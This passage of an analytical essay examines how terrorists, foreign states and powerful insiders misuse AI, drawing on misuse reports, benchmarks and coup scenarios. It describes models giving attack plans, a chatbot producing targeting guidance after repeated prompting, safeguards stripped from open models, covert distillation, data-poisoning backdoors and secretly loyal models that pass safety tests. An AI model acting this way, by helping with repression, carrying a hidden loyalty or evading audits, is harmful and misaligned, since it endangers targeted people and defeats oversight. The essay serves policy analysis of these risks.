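The pilot understates the problem in some ways, because the researchers asked each question once, in English, and covered only about a sixth of the misuses on their list. It may also overstate the problem, because nobody tried to carry out the instructions. Most participants in Hong and colleagues' study failed even though they too received plenty of good answers.

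Later tests also found that many models will help. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five of the more than 130 models tested failed an expanded version of the benchmark. A single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators.

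These results show that companies could refuse much more than they do, but not how many attacks that would prevent. Anderljung and Hazell's test suggests stricter refusals for requests that few honest people make, such as asking how to choose a crowded target and get past its guards. The case for withholding information about knives is weaker, because cooks, hunters and novelists also want it and attackers barely need it.

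### Propaganda and persuasion

Restrictions are least effective against propaganda. Klepper (2025) reports in *Making nightmares into reality* that Islamic State has used AI to make fake recordings of its leaders reciting scripture and to translate its messages quickly into many languages. A former CIA agent told him that such groups still regard the more sophisticated uses of AI as "aspirational". Juelich's later interviews suggest that description is out of date for Boko Haram.

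A company cannot withhold translation from extremists without withholding it from nearly everyone. A filter can catch open praise of Islamic State, but a supporter can write the slogan himself and use AI only for the layout. Social media platforms are better placed to act because they see what people publish and can remove it. CSIS also points out that most propaganda fails to persuade anyone, however cheaply a group can make it.

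Long private conversations with a chatbot are a different problem, because no platform moderator sees them. Emily Klein of Moonshot, which works against online threats, told DW that chatbots can validate a user's grievances and encourage their existing beliefs. She added that there is not necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. *Guardrails Under Test* gives this kind of influence more weight because small encouragements add up over a long exchange. Developers can respond by training a model not to flatter angry users and to notice when someone starts talking about violence. That would change how the model behaves with everyone and would not require anyone to decide who may have access.

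### Do rare catastrophes outweigh everything else?

Sceptics argue that AI mostly speeds up what terrorists already do. Broekaret and Clarke describe the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to buy and conceal. CSIS takes a similar view. A failed experiment can expose a group and get its members killed, so most groups stay with methods that work. Even very brutal groups have supporters they do not want to infect.

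The evidence on conventional attacks supports the sceptics. Boko Haram was fighting long before it had chatbots, and Juelich reports that AI has made its existing methods more effective but has not given it new kinds of weapons. Some of her interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI remains conventional.

The usual reply is that one catastrophe could kill more people than all ordinary attacks combined. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

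Whether the reply succeeds depends on how likely such an attack was without AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the death toll of 100 ordinary attacks a year from 10 people each to 12, which adds 200 deaths a year. Suppose AI also makes an attack that would kill a million people 1.4 times as likely. If the chance of that attack was 1 in 1,000 each year without AI, AI adds 400 deaths a year on average, twice the increase from ordinary attacks. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, AI adds only 40 deaths a year on average.

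Nobody knows the real figure, because no group has carried out an attack on that scale. The disagreement is partly about why none has. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of ability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. If that is right, a tool that supplies ability is dangerous. CSIS gives more weight to motive, because most terrorist organisations have historically shown little interest in true mass-casualty biological weapons. If lack of interest is the main reason, AI adds less to the danger.

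Large organisations with followers and political aims seem to lack a motive for mass killing. The people who do want mass death are mostly cults and individuals who hate society as a whole, and few of them have had laboratories or trained staff. Aum was a rare group with both the motive and the resources, and it still failed to make an effective biological weapon. The danger would grow sharply if AI let a few isolated people do what Aum could not do with all its money and scientists. The laboratory trial suggests that AI was not close to this in mid-2025. But waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack, so companies have good reason to restrict help with biological and chemical weapons while the evidence is still uncertain. They do not have the same reason to restrict everything else that might interest an extremist.

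### What downloadable models do to the case

Downloadable models make it doubtful that a refusal leaves the cell without help, as the argument so far has assumed. With their safeguards in place, these models can refuse as well as closed ones. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked alongside Claude as the safest in the first terrorism benchmark. But people can remove the safeguards, and others then share the altered copies. Tech Against Terrorism tested two such copies, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, a Turkish news report on the October tests, gives the example of a small Llama model from Meta whose safety score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3.

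*Guardrails Under Test* uses the sceptics' own premise to argue against them. If terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and hard to detect, an altered model on a private computer, which no company can monitor, is close to ideal.

For now, the largest open models need more computing power than an individual is likely to have at home, and removing a model's safeguards can make it less capable. Boko Haram's factions had specialist units but still used mainstream chatbots and paid for subscriptions. As long as groups prefer these services, the companies that run them may notice suspicious use and report it to the police. If refusals became much stricter, more groups might switch to altered models, where the companies could not detect them. Companies therefore have a reason to work on detecting suspicious users as well as refusing them.

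For mass-casualty weapons, the case depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed models, so help that a company withholds today may be available from a downloadable model within about a year. Models as good as those in Hong and colleagues' trial have therefore probably been available to download since some time in 2026, and the trial is a rough guide to what a novice could do with one after removing its safeguards. The trial's reassuring results can't be assumed to hold for the open models of 2027.

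When a company with closed models refuses to help with pathogens, it therefore mostly delays access to that help, unless the developers of open models withhold the same capability. A year's delay is still useful if governments use it to strengthen controls that do not depend on the model, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Even a terrorist cell running an altered model on its own computer would still have to buy its materials from a supplier.

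## Can access restrictions stop a foreign government?

A foreign government that loses access to one AI model has more alternatives than a terrorist cell does. Access restrictions are therefore unlikely to stop a capable state, though they may slow it down and make its work harder. The best evidence of their effect comes from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

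### Mali's phone surveillance platform

The consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform used a single Claude subscription in place of a team of engineers. According to Anthropic, the platform, called Lakana 360, collects call records, text messages and call audio from about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognise one person's voice on different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register.

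Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can see some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the court-order check from the part of the system that writes dossiers on phone numbers. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

Anthropic's ban came too late to affect the finished platform, which uses a local model. It would have mattered much more a few months earlier, when the project still depended on one person's account. Software that a model helped write keeps working after the developer loses access to the model, so the timing of a ban matters more here than it does with a scammer who needs the chatbot every day.

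### China's local security and religious-affairs offices

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but it traced three accounts there to people doing "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One account belonged to a city's cyber police unit, which used Claude to monitor online opinion, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports for supervisors.

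Another belonged to someone linked to a police academy. Claude refused this user's request for a weekly stability report, but after more prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". This meant stopping some from petitioning the authorities, and coercively questioning or closely monitoring others.

A local state security bureau held the third account and used it for daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same work. The manual included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

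The religious-affairs office that now does the work of many teams of analysts was a separate operation. Its targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and Falun Gong. The dossier templates had a place for each target's *zhuashou* ("grab handles"), meaning anything the state could use as leverage. The office also collected floor plans of places of worship.

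These offices could have done all of this with more staff. In a related case, AI supplied a skill the user lacked. Someone working in Chinese, probably for a contractor to state security, tried to recruit informants in Syria who had access to Uyghur armed units. The user knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. It declined some of the worst requests, such as help with covert interrogation.

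### Iran's two surveillance units

Anthropic banned 16 accounts that belonged to two units it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit has seven departments, has offices across the provinces, and claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. The unit used Claude to analyse about 155,000 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to watch.

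The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to do its engineering work. Its main product was a Firefox browser extension that looked like a tool for finding prayer times but harvested people's identities from social networks. The two units shared no staff or code, but both fed their findings into a central case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman listed their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action".

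Claude refused the units' open requests for profiling and propaganda but built much of the surveillance software. A page that looks up a record by phone number is ordinary programming that a delivery company might also want. The Malian project's requests also looked ordinary, as did those of a Russian buyer who used Claude to get around European trade controls through requests for quotes. A terrorist who wants to make a nerve agent eventually has to ask about nerve agents, but a ministry can get most of what it wants without mentioning repression. A filter strict enough to stop the ministry would also stop many honest programmers.

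### Espionage, weapons software and influence campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for hacking in September 2025. A year later, Anthropic was finding that criminals and lone activists, as well as state services, used similar, largely automated methods.

The main Russian case involves an operator whose work is consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. When security products detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to recognise an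 attacker's tools, and this kind of automation takes much of that time away.

Anthropic also describes six cases of work on conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One user, whom Anthropic links to Chinese military research institutions, built software for planning how to jam and suppress air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A Russian team wrote software for a swarm of attack drones, but Anthropic thinks its members were freelancers and not part of the state. A group in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

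Some governments wanted help with persuasion. Anthropic linked one campaign, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience. Anthropic found no foreign government behind other influence cases, including one in Kenya and one run by an Iranian opposition movement.

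### Scientists with links to states

The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists and, in one case, the operator of a platform that served dozens of scientists. All were trying to use Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it. One project was meant for a military research institute, another for a state-associated laboratory, and two belonged to state-supported research programmes. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries.

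Anthropic's filters worked well in two of the five cases. In one, they blocked the most worrying requests. In the other, they limited a researcher to the company's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help. In the remaining three cases, the filters mostly let the work through. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, but this was advanced research that might just as easily lead to a medicine.

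Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not take the cases as a sign of an imminent attack. But it concludes that no filter can reliably distinguish good intentions from bad in this kind of research, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

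### Where do blocked users go?

Some banned users regain access. The operator of the scientists' platform did so within days of Anthropic's ban in May. Others switch to another model, which is the main reason to doubt that restrictions do much against states. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some users had switched to open-source models when the company's safeguards and bans became too much trouble. The Chinese air-defence researcher was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude.

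A ban can still hinder a government that switches to another model, because the substitute may be worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that Claude saves a surveillance office 100 hours of work a week and the best model the office can download would save 90. A ban would then add only 10 hours of work a week. If the downloadable model would save only 20 hours, the ban would add 80. A restriction is therefore most useful when the restricted model is far better than the user's best alternative.

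In surveillance, that gap is probably small. Every surveillance case in the September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and none involved Anthropic's stronger Fable or Mythos models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has since released the weights of Kimi K3. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally scores higher than Claude Opus 4.8 but lower than Fable 5 on benchmarks that Moonshot published. A government with enough computing power can now run a model about as good as the ones in these cases without anyone's permission.

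But Chinese officials had capable domestic models and still went to the trouble of using Claude, an American model they were not supposed to have. They revealed the names of their targets and their internal manuals to an American company by using it. They must have found Claude considerably better or easier to use, which suggests that losing it would hinder their work, even if they could carry on without it.

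Anthropic found no misuse of its most restricted models apart from one case of a company trying to copy a model's abilities. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model before its release, and all of them failed. These findings are encouraging but do not prove that the restrictions work. The newer models may have been available for less time, and surveillance offices did not need them. A foreign intelligence service that gained access would also try harder than a criminal to stay hidden.

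### The limits of one company's evidence

Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. A state that is careful with its secrets would run a model on its own computers and never appear in a report like Anthropic's, so the cases probably overrepresent careless officials and contractors. Anthropic chose cases it found notable or new and says they are not typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how common state misuse is. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work and that its Chinese competitors cheat.

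The misuse cases in Anthropic's report include an Iranian user who compiled information for targeting US naval forces. The US military used Claude for intelligence and to help select targets in its strikes on Iran, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Anthropic's report does not count this as misuse, because the US military was an approved customer. There may be good reasons to treat the two differently, but an Iranian official would hardly accept that only one of them is misuse. The report is therefore evidence only about governments that Anthropic does not want as customers, since it leaves out harm done by approved ones.

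Companies also have trouble telling which users are states. Mali's intelligence service worked through a consultant. In the Syrian case, Anthropic had only low confidence that the recruiter was a contractor rather than state security itself. Even a company that turns away all customers from a country can't keep out a government that has someone else open the account.

### How can a state build a rival model?

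A government may not want access to a foreign model if its own companies can build a good one. Few countries can do this. China can, although US export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, but a country like Mali cannot. The controls therefore affect China most, even though it has the most alternatives to foreign models. They can still slow Chinese companies down, and one way for those companies to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

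Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about covertly distilling a competitor's model. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic detected such campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes the largest, which involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

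A campaign like this can get round restrictions on dangerous abilities as well as restrictions on access to the model. Anthropic's own research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects. The distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Once another company releases its weights, any government can use it, including one that could not have organised the campaign.

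Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some requests to Claude without telling the customers who made them. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. Both were using Claude but thought it was a Chinese model, so a regional block can fail even when the user hasn't tried to get past it.

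Stronger safeguards made some difference. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities. It gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. Zhipu still got some of what it wanted, which suggests that one company's safeguards are much less effective if its competitors do not match them.

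### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it reduces the time and money they need to train a leading model. They advised American companies to share intelligence, look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

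The agencies wrote that the campaigns probably took place with the Chinese government's "awareness", which is a weaker claim than that the government ordered them. The companies have their own commercial reasons to copy a better product, and most users of the resulting models are not officials. But whether the government ordered the campaigns may not matter much for a threat model, since it can use a domestic company's model either way.

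The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusation unfounded and credited China's progress to its own "technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

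The commerce ministry has a point about distillation, and the White House accepts it. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distillation has a vital role in making smaller models, and objected only to large, covert campaigns against American companies. But the ministry's reply does not explain the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described.

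It is less certain how much the Chinese companies gained. In July, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's GPT systems. Quartz (2026) reported that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable and using banned Nvidia servers obtained in Thailand. If both accusations are true, it is hard to know how much of the model's quality came from the distillation, the servers, or the work of Moonshot's own researchers.

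AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as partly a way to offset tighter limits on chips. Export controls on chips may therefore push Chinese companies towards copying US models, and a government that relies on these controls has more reason to help its own companies guard their models.

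### What would it take to stop the theft of a model?

Distillation usually produces an imperfect copy of a model's behaviour. A state that steals the weights gets the whole model and can use it without the company filtering or monitoring its requests. It can also train away any remaining refusals. It needs powerful computers to run the model, but a state capable of the theft probably has them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, found 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It set out five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker that a company at that level could probably keep out.

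| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
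| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

The difference between the fourth and fifth levels depends on how badly a state wants the model. The same intelligence service might give up on stealing a company's weights when they are one target among hundreds, but succeed when its leaders make them a national priority. As models become more valuable, a company may therefore need better security just to stay as safe.

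In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A company trying to keep foreign governments out may therefore have to depend on its own government and give it more access. Better security below the fifth level is still worth having because most states are not among the few most capable, and each improvement forces those few to commit more people and money to an operation that might fail.

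The levels cover only theft. The strongest vault in the world would not have stopped the consultant in Bamako, who had an ordinary subscription.

### What Biopreparat suggests about state weapons programmes

Aum Shinrikyo failed to make a biological weapon partly because its virologist lacked expertise and could not ask for help. The Soviet Union, which did not have this problem, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built up Biopreparat, a secret programme disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Anthropic notes that Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and described scientists who learned the programme's real purpose only when promoted into an inner circle.

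Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, operated without AI. A state with good universities, secure laboratories and years to work can hire the expertise that a terrorist would have to get from a chatbot. AI might still speed up a state programme or let it attempt something harder, but a refusal that would stop a novice might delay the state by only a few months.

The deception also creates a problem for trusted access. A company can check that an applicant is a real scientist at a real institution and has an honest reason for asking. Most of Biopreparat's researchers could have passed those checks, because they believed their own explanations of their work. Vetting would have to cover the institution as well as the person, including who pays for the work and whether outsiders can inspect it. A company can do some of this, but governments have far more of the relevant information.

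AI could also make a programme like Biopreparat easier to hide. The Soviet Union had to deceive thousands of people, and one who knew the truth eventually told the Americans. If AI systems took over much of the research, a future programme might need far fewer scientists, so fewer people could defect and reveal it. Withholding the strongest research models from states might then help more by keeping them reliant on many people than by denying them knowledge.

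### Can deterrence do what restriction cannot?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes different tools against terrorists and against states. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. For terrorists and other "rogue actors", they recommend denying access, much as governments try to keep uranium from such groups. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard their model weights, and developers would build safeguards into their models.

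Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely mainly on deterrence to restrain rival great powers. They think a state that saw a competitor trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would have strong reasons to stop it, because the competitor might dominate everyone else if it succeeded, or harm everyone if it lost control of the system. The threatened state could steal information about the project, secretly corrupt its training, attack its computers openly or, in the end, bomb the data centre. Because each side knows the other could do this, neither should try to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the United States and China.

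It broadly makes sense to rely on deterrence against states and on access restrictions against terrorist groups. A state is hard to cut off from AI, but it may be deterred by threats to its cities, leaders and economy. A terrorist group may have nothing that anyone can threaten, but it is much easier to keep away from a large cluster of chips.

This kind of deterrence is meant for an extreme case, however. No country will sabotage a data centre because Mali listens to its citizens' phone calls or because a Chinese police unit has made a list of ten people. In most of Anthropic's surveillance cases, the victims were the state's own citizens or people in exile, and no foreign power is likely to risk a war for them. The deterrence therefore doesn't cover most of the state misuse that is happening now. Sanctions, criminal charges and public exposure are more proportionate to this misuse, but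 authoritarian governments have put up with all of them before.

Deterrence may also fail in the extreme case. A training run that leads to superintelligence may look from the outside like one that leads to a better chatbot, whereas a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. A state might therefore strike too late, or attack an ordinary project in a panic. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states make clear which acts would provoke which responses, place data centres away from cities and allow some form of inspection. These measures would help, but rivals would have to agree on which projects are dangerous when even the developers may not know. Strong security could make the problem worse, because a rival that cannot see inside a project has more reason to fear it.

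Denial and deterrence are also harder to separate than the scheme implies. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a strong model, terrorists can download them, whatever restrictions American companies impose. Denying capabilities to terrorists therefore depends on cooperation between states that are supposed to be deterring each other. This cooperation is possible, since neither the United States nor China wants a terrorist to start a pandemic. Some groups also don't fit the scheme's division between states and terrorists. The Houthi movement governs much of northern Yemen and has missiles and a population to look after, but few countries recognise it as a government.

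Deterrence can supplement restrictions on states, then, but it leaves most of the everyday cases to the companies and governments that control access.

### What do restrictions gain against a state?

Access restrictions delay a foreign government somewhat, and the length of the delay depends on what else it can use. A state building surveillance software may lose a few weeks setting up a downloadable model. A state that wants the strongest hacking or research abilities may have to wait until open models catch up, which has recently taken less than a year. In the meantime, the makers of widely used software can fix flaws before foreign intelligence services use AI to find them.

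Restrictions also use up a state's money and staff time, which some states can spare more easily than others. Alibaba could absorb the loss of nearly 5,000 accounts. Mali's intelligence service might have struggled to replace its consultant's AI model halfway through the project, because Mali has fewer engineers and no large AI companies of its own. Restrictions are therefore likely to work best against poorer governments, including some very repressive ones, and worst against the great powers that mainly concern American policymakers.

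Controlling access to a model can also give its developer warning of what foreign governments are doing, a benefit that is easy to overlook. Anthropic learned how a Chinese security bureau was training its staff, which Iranian units shared a database and what a Russian operator was stealing, because all of them used its model. In many of these cases, it passed information to governments and other companies. It could not have done so if they had used a downloaded model. For that reason, it may sometimes make sense to study a hostile user briefly before closing the account, as long as the model gives no serious help in the meantime.

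A warning is useful only to people who can act on it. Ukrainian officials can change their passwords, and organisers in Vancouver can tell the Canadian police. The ten citizens named in the Chinese guidance have much less protection, because the police they would normally turn to are part of the system watching them.

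## What changes when the misuser holds power at home, or is competing for it?

Most access restrictions keep a capability away from outsiders, so they offer little protection to people whose own government turns AI against them. Buck Shlegeris separates two meanings of "misuse" for this reason. In the first, AI gives weak actors an offence-dominant capability, one that helps attackers more than defenders, as it would if Aum Shinrikyo had an AI virologist. In the second, AI gives people who already have power far more of it. A president might use AI to escape the limits on the office, or the head of an AI company might use it to take over the state.

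Shlegeris argues that misuse by weak actors and misuse by powerful people need different solutions. A developer can hold back weak actors by training models to refuse harmful requests, or by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. These measures do little to stop a chief executive who decides how the company trains its models, or a government that takes over the company. Shlegeris thinks many discussions of misuse use terrorists as their example but imply that the same safeguards would also work against powerful people.

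### Can a model's refusal stop the person in charge?

Misuse is hard to prevent when the misuser already has authorised access. A president who controls an AI project doesn't need to steal the weights, and a company's leaders control the computers that run its filters.

One reply to Shlegeris is that refusals may still hinder an insider. Suppose a chief executive asks the company's ordinary model to help overthrow the government, and it refuses. The executive then needs a "helpful-only" model, a version with few of the usual safeguards. If the company logs every use of that version and requires a second person's approval, the executive has to persuade someone or leave a record. Without reliable refusals, the company would need the same controls on every model its leaders use, which would slow their ordinary work so much that the controls might not last.

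The reply works best when a request is plainly criminal, but much abuse of power doesn't look criminal. An official who wants to punish the opposition can ask for a list of charities with late tax returns, then investigate only the ones that support the other party. The model receives what looks like a routine request from someone whose job is to make it. In Mali, Claude removed the court-order check from a surveillance system because a consultant asked it to. Security against insiders doesn't help either, since the official has broken no access rules.

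A leader may also be able to have an AI's safeguards removed. A chief executive can order staff to train a version without them, and a government can demand one as a condition of a contract. The AI's refusals therefore help most when the leader needs other people to get around them and those people might say no.

### Why has seizing power needed so many people?

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power, usually by people who already hold some of it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explains how coups work without AI. In a military coup, senior officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a leader who took office lawfully gradually removes the checks on that office, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly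 healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020.

Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain military coups. Soldiers do not want to fight their own army, so each tries to join the side that will win. The plotters have to convince them that everyone else has already given in. They might capture a radio station and announce a victory, or call the commanders together, declare that everyone present supports the coup and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way if the rest can't safely find out what their colleagues think.

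A coup depends on other people, so it can fail at many points. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can leak the plans, and workers can go on strike. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one after widespread discontent. The soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else and could not run the country without other people's cooperation.

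### How could AI replace the supporters?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what might happen if leaders no longer needed those people. It assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Armies and governments would adopt such AI for ordinary reasons, such as keeping up with rivals or saving money. Each job it took over would remove a person who might have refused an illegal order or reported it. An AI system's loyalty depends on how somebody trained it, so a leader would not have to earn and keep it as they must with people.

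Forethought identifies three conditions that would make a coup more likely:

- **Loyalty to a leader:** AI systems in the army, the government or an AI company openly obey one person.
- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems appear to serve an institution but work for somebody else.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else.

Military AI could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military robots to follow orders. If war seemed near, developers might hurriedly train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority when they conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order. Training them to always follow the law would not fully solve the problem, because in a constitutional crisis the courts, the legislature and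 the head of state may disagree about what the law is.

The three conditions open up several routes to power.

| Route | What it requires | Who might take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving orders to military AI | Robots or drones that replace soldiers and obey one person | A head of state or senior officer |
| Using a secret loyalty in military AI | The same kind of forces, built with a compromised model | Most likely the head of an AI company |
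| Hacking military AI | The same kind of forces, and hacking abilities far better than the defenders' | Officials or executives with exclusive access |
| Building an army in secret | AI that can design and manufacture weapons almost without human workers | The head of an AI company, or a leader who abuses military procurement |
| Removing checks from within | AI for surveillance, propaganda and legal strategy | An elected leader |
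| Staging a conventional military coup | Officers who all rely on one AI adviser that the plotters can hack | Senior officers |

Removing checks on power from within requires the least new technology. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they do not fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor law against opponents and ignore the same offences by supporters, without passing a new law. A Chinese religious-affairs office that replaced teams of analysts with an AI assistant is early evidence that AI can save this much labour. A leader could remove many checks this way before anyone could say when the coup had happened.

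### Could a model be secretly loyal to someone?

In Forethought's scenario for secret loyalties, the head of an AI company first replaces the research staff with AI systems that follow orders. The executive tells these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation does the same to its successors. The army later buys a system descended from these models, which passes every safety test and then takes part in a coup. An executive who tried this today would need help from many skilled employees, any of whom could expose the plan, but might not need to tell anyone once AI can do the research alone.

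*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes three ways to make a model serve an attacker. The crudest is to give it a general political bias, which ordinary testing should reveal fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase. The most advanced is to make the model pursue the attacker's interests on its own initiative in many situations, without a trigger.

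It is already possible to plant backdoors in AI models. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to create one, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training. The text later let users get past the safeguards of its R1 model. An insider with access to all the training data should find this easier than an outsider does.

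A model with a backdoor is still far from one that schemes patiently for a chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the intelligence, independence and understanding of their own situation to do that, though they thought models might develop them soon. It is also uncertain whether anyone would detect such scheming. Forethought concedes that methods for detecting secret loyalties will improve along with methods for creating them, but it worries more that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to the model and its training data.

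### How does restricting access create exclusive access?

Restrictions that protect the public from terrorists can also create exclusive access to AI. A company that develops an AI system with superhuman hacking or weapons-design abilities has good reason to keep it from the public, and may then decide to keep it from most employees too. Forethought expects these limits to apply less strictly to senior people. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use to get more work done or to reduce legal risk, and a head of state could demand it for national security. Each step might look reasonable, yet a handful of people could end up with abilities that nobody else has.

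Governments could take this further by merging several AI projects into one. Forethought notes that a US congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI, named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. A single project would be easier to guard against foreign spies, but it would leave no rival with similar AI to oppose whoever ran it.

The advantage a company's leaders get from withholding a model depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company keeps its best model to itself for six months. At an ordinary pace, its leaders are six months ahead of the public. If AI has taken over the research and progress is ten times as fast, the same delay gives them a lead equal to five years of progress at the ordinary pace. A delay that was harmless when the company adopted it could become dangerous even if the policy stays the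 same.

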